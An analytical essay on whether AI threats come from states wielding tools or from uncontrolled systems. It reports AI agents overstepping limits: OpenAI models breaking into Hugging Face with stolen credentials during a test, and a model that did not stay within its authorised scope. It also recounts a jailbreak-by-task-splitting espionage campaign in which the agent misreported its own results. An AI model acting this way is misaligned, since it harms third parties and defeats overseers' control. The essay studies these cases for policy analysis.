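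The controls first cover familiar cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. But companies are also to monitor the "alignment" of their models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, and to ensure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘President of the Unites States’*, mentions no adversary, which was new for a White House text. It covers a model that breaks into a hospital's computers while completing some other task, without a criminal telling it to.

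The measure attached to the promise is weak. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the accord carries no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish their audit results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the accord describes legislation only as something that may make sense "over time". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of them is surely what happens if a company releases a model after an auditor finds that the company can't control it.

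The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. Crowell & Moring quote the reason, which was to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order also asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. Another order signed the same day revamped the website America.gov around a chatbot, which officials are now to call super intelligence too. Researchers use the word for systems that some of them doubt anyone could control. Officials use it as praise, which may make warnings harder to write, since an official who wants to raise a concern about superintelligence in the older sense now needs another word.

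On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, including the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring quote its purpose as ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World". The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

In 2021 the commission defined a threat in a way that required an adversary. The clearest break from that approach came on 16 October 2026, in voluntary practices from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which deals mainly with foreign adversaries. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither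 an operator nor an adversary directed it. They distinguish such incidents from attacks in which an adversary directs the agent.

The category is narrower than loss of control. An agent that reads a forbidden file and stops when its operator notices has perhaps caused a control incident, but nobody has lost control of it for long. The practices are aimed mainly at companies that train and test advanced agents, and the Eurasia Review article says that countries still lack a common way to record near misses. It recommends that each record state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. Without such records, the new category will be of little help to officials in another country who see only the damage.

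The table puts the main documents side by side.

| Document | Who is dangerous | What AI is called | Risks, in order | Loss of control, and any measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | China, then Russia, rogue states, terrorists, criminals | The "most powerful tools in generations" | Information operations, data harvesting, cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, biotechnology | Not among the threats; testing for reliability |
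| White House memorandum, October 2024 | Strategic competitors | An "era-defining technology" | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour | Partly; voluntary tests of models |
| White House action plan, July 2025 | Global competitors, malicious users | A means to "global technological dominance" | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction | Partly; research on control and interpretability |
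| US National Security Strategy, late 2025 | Rival states | A field to lead in | Falling behind | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Rivals that adopt AI faster | A source of military advantage | Delay | No; accepts imperfect alignment |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | Adversaries | A help to adversaries | False information, stronger foreign militaries | Absent from press accounts |
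| White House science strategy, August 2026 | "Potential adversaries" | An area of "competitive advantage" | Rival investment, ways around US strength, disruption of supplies, theft | Not among the listed challenges |
| Accord with companies, September 2026 | Nobody in particular | "Super intelligence" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended access | Partly; company controls and audits, no penalties |
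| US practices on control incidents, October 2026 | An agent that nobody directed | Highly capable agents | Breaches of task limits or oversight | Yes; voluntary practices |
| UK Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Russia, then China | A military priority | State attack | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Criminals and other misusers, AI systems | A technology to test | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Yes; tests and an alignment fund |
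| China's security white paper, 2025 | Outside powers, their helpers at home | One of several new technologies | Political security first | Not as a separate risk |
| China's AI safety framework, 2024 and 2025 | Developers, users, the systems themselves | A technology with built-in faults | Technical faults, dangers in use, wider effects | Yes; human fallback, a guiding principle |
| Canada's cyber assessment, 2025–26 | China, Russia, Iran, criminals | Something that improves attacks | State attacks, then crime | No |

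The entries marked "yes" in the last column come from bodies that test AI systems or set technical standards. Most of the bodies marked "no" wrote for leaders, generals or diplomats. All three documents marked "partly" came from the White House. Companies also signed the September accord, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had seen their own models misbehave.

### Why governments write these documents

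These documents were written on request, and the request settles much of their content, so it would be a mistake to read them as records of what their writers privately think. The web introduction to NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes the commission's mandate as making recommendations to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Congress required the August 2026 science strategy, and the White House had to submit it in support of the National Security Strategy, so it could hardly have listed dangers that differed from that document's. Intelligence agencies mainly watch foreigners, so a threat assessment may leave out an American company's runaway AI agent only because other bodies are responsible for watching American companies.

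One purpose of describing AI risk as competition with China is to justify requests for funding. The 2021 commission wanted the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Asking Congress for that much money requires a reason that members of both parties accept, and competition with China has been one of the few. The commissioners included senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose companies stood to sell computing services to the government. They may still have been right about China, and few other people knew as much about the subject.

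Governments also write strategies for foreign audiences. By promising "unchallenged" dominance, the United States urges allies to buy American and tries to deter rivals from competing, although under the bargaining model the promise may also give rivals a reason to act early. The 2021 commission intended its nuclear recommendation for Moscow and Beijing from the start. When Chinese diplomats stress international governance, they are speaking partly to countries that resent being told to choose a side.

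The third purpose is coalition building. The commission proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies. Shared fear of authoritarian states is a good basis for such a coalition, and a better one than fear of domestic companies' products, because the allies would then have to agree on which American firm to worry about. The September accord needed the support of six competing firms and a president who opposed new rules, so it is unsurprising that the text is one page long and has no penalties. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

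The documents are decent evidence of what officials thought would persuade their readers, but weaker evidence of what they believed. For example, the commission Schmidt chaired in 2021 left uncontrolled AI out of its five threats, but in 2025 he and his co-authors named it as a threat alongside rival states and terrorists. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or he may have held much the same view in 2021 and decided that a 15-person commission writing for Congress was not the place to express it.

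A mention of loss of control is probably stronger evidence of what a government believes than silence is. Suppose that half of all governments privately worry about it, and that worried governments mention it in 30 per cent of their strategies, while the others mention it in 10 per cent to sound responsible. Finding no mention then lowers the chance that a government is worried from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent, while finding one raises it to 75 per cent. After an embarrassing incident, however, unworried governments have more reason to bring up the subject. If public alarm led them to do so in 25 per cent of their strategies, a mention would raise the chance only to about 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that neither the accord nor the silence in earlier strategies is strong evidence of whether governments are worried.

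Spending is better evidence of a government's priorities than its statements are. Britain committed £15 million to its alignment fund and £1 billion or more, about 67 times as much, to a network of sensors and weapons. The comparison is rough because research grants cost less than military hardware and the AI Security Institute also has its own budget. Still, the figures suggest that in 2025 the British government took loss of control seriously enough to pay researchers to study it, while planning its armed forces around AI that follows orders.

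## Do states control the AI systems they are said to wield?

AI adds to a state's power only if the state can use it. Private companies build nearly all the leading systems, so a government that wants to use one must first persuade or compel a company to cooperate. It may be able to stop the company from selling a model, obtain the model for its own armed forces, or decide which requests the model will refuse. In 2026 the US government tried all three with Anthropic, and was much more successful at blocking sales than at directing the company.

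### Companies as powers of their own

Some writers argue that technology companies are now actors in their own right. The best-known version of this argument is the political scientist Ian Bremmer's 2021 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, which describes a "technopolar" world in which companies compete with states for influence. Bremmer argued that the largest firms have a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they write its rules and decide who may enter. For example, after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without an order from a court or agency. Bremmer left open whether companies or governments would prevail, and in a 2025 follow-up he was more worried about the two merging.

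*Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) applies a similar idea to decisions about war in smaller states such as Australia. AI depends on data, computing power, cables, energy and skilled staff, and a few American companies dominate much of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, hold an estimated 70 per cent of the world's cloud market. Hammond-Errey argues that these companies could coerce a small state by threatening to withdraw a service, influence it by shaping policy or public opinion, or offer it incentives. In 2024 Australia announced an AU$2 billion partnership under which a local Amazon subsidiary will run the cloud for the country's top-secret military and intelligence data.

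Her strongest case is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relied on after Russia's invasion in 2022. SpaceX supplied it voluntarily, and Elon Musk, who controls the company, has said that he refused a Ukrainian request to switch the service on near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. This is an unusually clear example of a businessman deciding what an army can do. The Pentagon later bought Starlink for Ukraine under an ordinary contract.

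This is better evidence of dependence than of coercion over going to war. Starlink affected how Ukraine fought a war that Russia had started, and Hammond-Errey names no government that went to war, or stayed out of one, because a company wanted it to, though she notes that few studies examine how governments outside the United States make such decisions. Another of her examples suggests that the state is in charge. In May 2025 Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies that it suspended services to the court. Either way, officials in Europe and Australia had at least as much reason to worry about Washington as about Microsoft.

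### What companies need from states

State-centrists can reply that companies depend on governments for courts to enforce their contracts, land and electricity for their data centres, and permission to trade in advanced chips. A company cannot move a data centre abroad when a law changes. In May 2025 the White House designated AI data centres as critical defence facilities and ordered the rapid deployment of nuclear reactors to power them. This helps the companies but also gives the government a greater say in what they do. The five largest American technology companies have almost twice the revenue of Australia's governments, as Hammond-Errey points out, but they cannot tax, conscript or arrest anybody.

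Government contracts give a state less leverage. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A threat simply to stop buying would have put little pressure on Anthropic, and the Pentagon went well beyond that.

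### The Department of War and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", the radio station WFMD reports. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was more about who was entitled to refuse an operation than about any operation the Pentagon had planned.

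On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. The court called the record supporting these measures "slim".

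Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled that a designation under one law was illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend a parallel designation under another law. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.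 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the rehearing.

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that military authority and operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. The department did not get Claude without the restrictions, but it kept control over whom it bought from. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

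Switching suppliers works well if another good one will accept the government's terms. Suppose each of the three replacements has a 30 per cent chance of refusing some use the Pentagon wants. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is only about 3 per cent. But AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers, and if all three therefore made the same decision, the chance would be 30 per cent.

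The court's reasoning also creates a problem for the tool framing. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing work the military considered authorised. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. But the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

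Any company that trains a model for the Pentagon has similar power over it. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling presumptively applies a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor. If the judges understood the technology correctly, a military AI system's effects depend on its maker's purposes as well as its user's, whereas rifle makers do not have that kind of influence over a rifle they have already delivered.

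Governments may also fail to keep track of the AI on their own networks. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, relaying a WIRED investigation, reports that a contractor connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found that the allegations had no merit.

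### The June export directive

On 12 June, three months after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before providing its best models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Officials had reportedly learned that users could get around the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe the episode in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft released before peer review.

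Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails, 19 days after the first letter. Legal commentators said the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips and transfers of model weights.

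Of the 2026 cases, this one best supports state-centrism. One letter made a leading company withdraw its best products worldwide, against its commercial interest. But the order was crude, because it shut out Americans as well as the foreigners Washington wanted to exclude. The tighter guardrails suggest that a government able to stop a model can also bargain for some control over the model's behaviour. In principle, the same government could refuse a licence until a company removed restrictions that the Pentagon disliked.

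### Beijing and everyone else

China's government has more direct means of controlling its companies. The Communist Party has committees inside large firms, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group that would have been the world's largest, shortly after the company's founder criticised them in public. A Chinese company seems very unlikely to refuse a request from the army and then sue it.

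But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Beijing can forbid the next release, but it cannot recall a model that people abroad have downloaded or control how they use it. In this respect the United States has more control, because an American company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers.

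A state can also use AI that analysts would credit to its rival. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Any measure of the "AI balance of power" that counts Claude as an American capability would leave out this kind of use by a rival state.

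States that host no leading developer have even less control. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but still had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

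A poorer state can keep some independence by running open models on its own hardware, for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would protect it against a sudden shutdown, but the models would usually be behind the frontier. Europe built the Galileo satellite system partly because Washington could deny it GPS, and countries may duplicate AI for the same reason. State-centrists would expect worried states to behave this way. Hammond-Errey is right that smaller states are losing autonomy, but in the June shutdown the US government made the decision that cut them off.

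### Companies that stopped on their own

Later in the summer, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, companies began to stop work themselves. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

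The companies presented these as their own decisions, while Trump was saying that the country would not put on brakes. Even the White House accord of 29 September left companies to run their own controls. A state-centrist could reply that the companies feared investigations, new laws or another letter from the Commerce Department, and that may well be part of the explanation. Even if so, some of the work behind American AI strength stopped for a time without anyone in government choosing to stop it.

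Competition limits this independence. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning resembles Waltz's account of states, although companies have a government above them that could make them all pause together.

Voluntary pauses are also of limited use in diplomacy. Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure rivals that it won't use AI to threaten their survival. A pause by OpenAI gives Beijing little such reassurance, because Washington didn't order it and the company can end it at any time. Chinese officials who regard American laboratories as arms of the government might misread the pause as an official signal or a trick.

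### Companies as national assets

In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe advanced AI as having moved from commercial software to technologies seen as strategic national assets. State-centrists can use this description to account for much of the power that companies hold. Governments license access to their national assets, deny them to rivals and trade them for political concessions, and the June directive and the deal with the Emirates fit this pattern. The Pentagon's search for new suppliers fits too, since a government with several similar assets can do without one of them.

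The approach works less well when a company has a policy of its own, because a company, unlike an oilfield, can attach conditions to the use of what it produces. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn worldwide, but it still could not get Claude for its own forces on the terms it wanted. A scholar who records only that the United States "has" Anthropic will miss this limit, along with decisions about publishing weights or stopping a training run, which can change what several states can do.

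A government could deal with much of this by nationalising its laboratories, because officials would then decide which restrictions to keep and when to pause. But a change of owner would not alter a model's weights, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits under the company that trained it.

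## What is the case that the state-centric tool framing is correct?

People who defend the framing claim that AI's serious security harms come from what people, and above all governments, decide to do with it, and that governments are the ones able to prevent those harms. A person can accept the second claim and reject the first. Nearly everyone, for example, thinks governments are the ones able to prevent flood damage, but not that floods come from human decisions. Each argument for the framing therefore has to be checked against both claims.

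### The record so far

AI has already contributed to many deaths, and in the best-documented cases someone intended to kill. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said a targeting system had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a check had found it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts.

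If the officers' account is right, Lavender may have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The software made those errors, but commanders knew its error rate and kept using it. According to the same officers, commanders also set how many civilians a strike could kill, and in the first weeks they allowed 15 or 20 for a junior militant. An explanation of the deaths that left out those decisions would miss most of what happened.

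In Ukraine, AI has mainly solved the technical problem of Russian jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds of flight. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar reported in March 2025 that drones able to guide themselves over that last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for those steered by hand. A unit might therefore need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The pilot usually still picks the target.

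The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is a harder case for the tool framing because the AI did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a handful of break-ins succeeded. In one sequence, Anthropic's agent spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. The agent later spent two to six hours going through a stolen database, and a person needed five to 20 minutes to decide what to take.

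In those few minutes, people made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, authorised the step from scouting to attack, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to keep. They also had to deceive the agent by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic adds that the agent sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Although Anthropic credits the agent with 80 to 90 per cent of the effort, the operation's purpose came almost entirely from people.

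Cases like this are no longer rare. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists labels for 37 groups. The report counts only misuse, so the number shows that spies and criminals use AI a good deal, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems cause harm unprompted.

The record also has at least one exception. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A defender of the framing can correctly reply that people set the test and wrote the tasks. But that shows only that human decisions led to the harm, and the tool framing requires that the harm serve a human purpose. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Still, one break-in that killed nobody is minor compared with two wars, and the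 record argument is right as a description of the harm AI has done so far.

The case for the state-centric tool framing is much weaker as a forecast. Suppose that leaving a test environment and breaking into another company takes ten steps. A system that completes each step half the time will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that completes each step 90% of the time will succeed about 35 times in 100. The two systems may have the same aims, but an analyst could learn almost nothing about the second from years without an incident involving the first. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that people had often dismissed warnings of such an incident as hypothetical or alarmist.

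The same arithmetic applies to misuse, since spies and armies also gain from more capable systems. It therefore shows only that uncontrolled AI's past share of the harm is a poor guide to its future share, not that the share will grow.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the future to resemble the past because they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They use "normal" for technologies that can change the world but that people can still steer.

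Narayanan and Kapoor, like Ding, start from slow diffusion, and they divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. In an example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, a language model is the new capability, an AI code editor is the product built on it, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt to software tailored to each of them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, since products need testing, users need time to learn, and organisations and laws change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, which leaves governments and firms many chances to intervene after a new model appears.

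Narayanan and Kapoor's second step separates capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much of the world it can change, which depends on the access people give it. A model might be able to run a bank better than any banker and still be unable to move money until a bank lets it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power are outside the system and should stay there, so that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their view that working with AI and controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

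Their most disputed claim is that people can control AI without first aligning it. They say that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They propose methods already used in other industries, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system no more access than its job requires. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

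The argument concludes that if nobody can predict which harms will appear, governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The law journal Jotwell notes that this argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of risk. Thompson argued that extraordinary government action is justified because AI's dangers are emergent and unknown even to its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a measure is more extraordinary the more it rests on undemonstrated harms, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They judged voluntary testing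 before release fairly modest by this standard. They did not strongly object to chip export controls either, but thought them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that their argument about misuse does not depend on slow diffusion, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If that chokepoint stops 90 per cent of attacks and then fails, every attack gets through. Three independent defences that each stop 60 per cent let through about 6 per cent, or 16 per cent if one of them fails.

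A day later, they and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

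The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually, at least at first, but argues that this does not make AI a normal tool. The objection is sound, because a technology could spread slowly and still be beyond its makers' control.

The Hugging Face break-in, two months after the May essay, raises a more specific problem. If risks arise at deployment, a model being tested inside a laboratory should be fairly safe, because it has no customers and no place in the economy. But OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal evaluation, before most of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could take effect. The agents also used stolen credentials to gain access nobody had given them, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms they turned capability into power without human permission.

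Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test and failed to watch it closely, and that ordinary precautions might have stopped the agents. If so, the incident supports their view that control is not especially hard. It also suggests that a leading company may neglect such precautions, which is a problem for any policy that relies on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also limited for security scholars because it sets military AI aside. They compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents at nuclear power stations, where the harm was mostly local and each country had its own reasons to regulate, so no race followed. They grant that nuclear weapons are different. A scholar who wants to apply "normal technology" to armed forces therefore has to supply the argument for doing so.

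The tool framing's policy of resilience is better supported than its account of where threats come from. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway AI agent encrypted the originals. If resilience works against all three, its success is not evidence that only criminals and governments are serious threats.

### Nuclear weapons still deter

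In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI would free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to give a state either the ability to disarm its enemy in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are very unlikely.

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. A defender can cheaply lower the odds further by using decoys or by moving its forces at random, which no computer could predict. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile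 submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign anti-submarine forces.

Even a perfect missile shield would not prevent nuclear attack, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon asks why a desperate government could not hide small nuclear devices abroad in the same way. He accepts that AGI would matter in conventional war but guesses that it would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. Cyber penetration might also discourage attacks, because a general who suspects that an enemy is inside his systems will be less confident in a complicated plan.

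Fearon takes wider access to weapons of mass destruction, mainly biological, chemical and perhaps radiological ones, more seriously. If anyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries somewhat less about states, because other states can deter them and a pathogen might infect their own population. The United States and China might cooperate against this kind of terrorism, as Washington and Moscow did against nuclear proliferation, but monitoring biology would be much harder because it has so many valuable peaceful uses. Fearon also expects AGI to make propaganda and subversion more effective.

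Fearon barely discusses uncontrolled AI in the chapter. He sets aside artificial entities with their own agency and writes about AGI as something with a "master". AI safety researchers use "escape" for a system that gets away from its developers, but Fearon uses it for people gaining unregulated access to AI and finding malicious uses for it. He comes closest to the subject when he imagines AGI brainwashing or extorting the officials who run a country's nuclear forces. He admits he is not sure what anyone could do about that, but he does not ask whom the AGI would be working for.

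Part of his argument would also apply to an AI system acting for itself. Such a system could not predict a coin toss either, and a plan with thousands of untested steps would be no more reliable because a machine had devised it. His point about deterrence does not apply, because the system has no cities that an adversary could threaten to destroy.

Fearon's chapter is therefore good evidence that many governments should fear a rival's AGI less than they do. It offers less support for the state-centric tool framing as a whole, because the threat he ranks highest comes from individuals and small groups. This view still treats AI as a tool, but it is much less state-centric.

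### Who can act

Even people who think AI systems may turn on their makers have to address their proposals to governments, because only governments can back a law with penalties, inspect a company against its will, or order soldiers to destroy a data centre. The clearest example of this power is the June 2026 export directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI did so.

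The day after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from AI, the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue, and no industry association could impose anything comparable.

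This argument is convincing about remedies, and it shows why state-centric analysis remains useful to people who reject the rest of the framing. But it does not establish what causes the problem. Only governments could organise the eradication of smallpox, and that is not evidence that smallpox was an instrument of state policy.

In practice, it is easy to slide from one claim to the other. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief about the race for AGI lists the dangers as AI-enabled cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, misuse by malicious actors and inadvertent escalation. It recommends intelligence sharing with allies, shared safety standards and agreements modelled on Cold War arms control. States can do all of these things, and they already know how to discuss the dangers listed. The article does not mention loss of control, although shared safety standards would be one of the better measures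 against it.

A government has the authority to threaten a rival or compel a company, but it also needs to know the cause of the problem to choose between them. Threats may restrain a rival government, while a company whose agent has escaped needs to stop the agent and hand over its logs.

### Who is to blame

The strongest moral objection to calling a machine an actor is that doing so excuses the people responsible. This is clearest in Gaza, where a phrase like "the system marked him" can hide the roles of an officer who spent 20 seconds on the decision and a commander who accepted the error rate. Toni Erskine raises a similar worry in her work on misplaced responsibility.

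Kate Klonick, a law professor, applies the argument to the Hugging Face attack. She notes that OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for the tests, and quotes a security specialist, Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In her view, OpenAI then flattered its product by presenting the models as so capable that they broke out. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise them. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the attack.

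Klonick thinks that misdescribing the incident leads to laws that address the wrong problem. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but the incident revealed that a company had switched off safeguards and built its test environment badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what companies do with models internally. She would require firms to report incidents, submit their containment to independent audits, meet security standards for internal tests and pay for harm to third parties.

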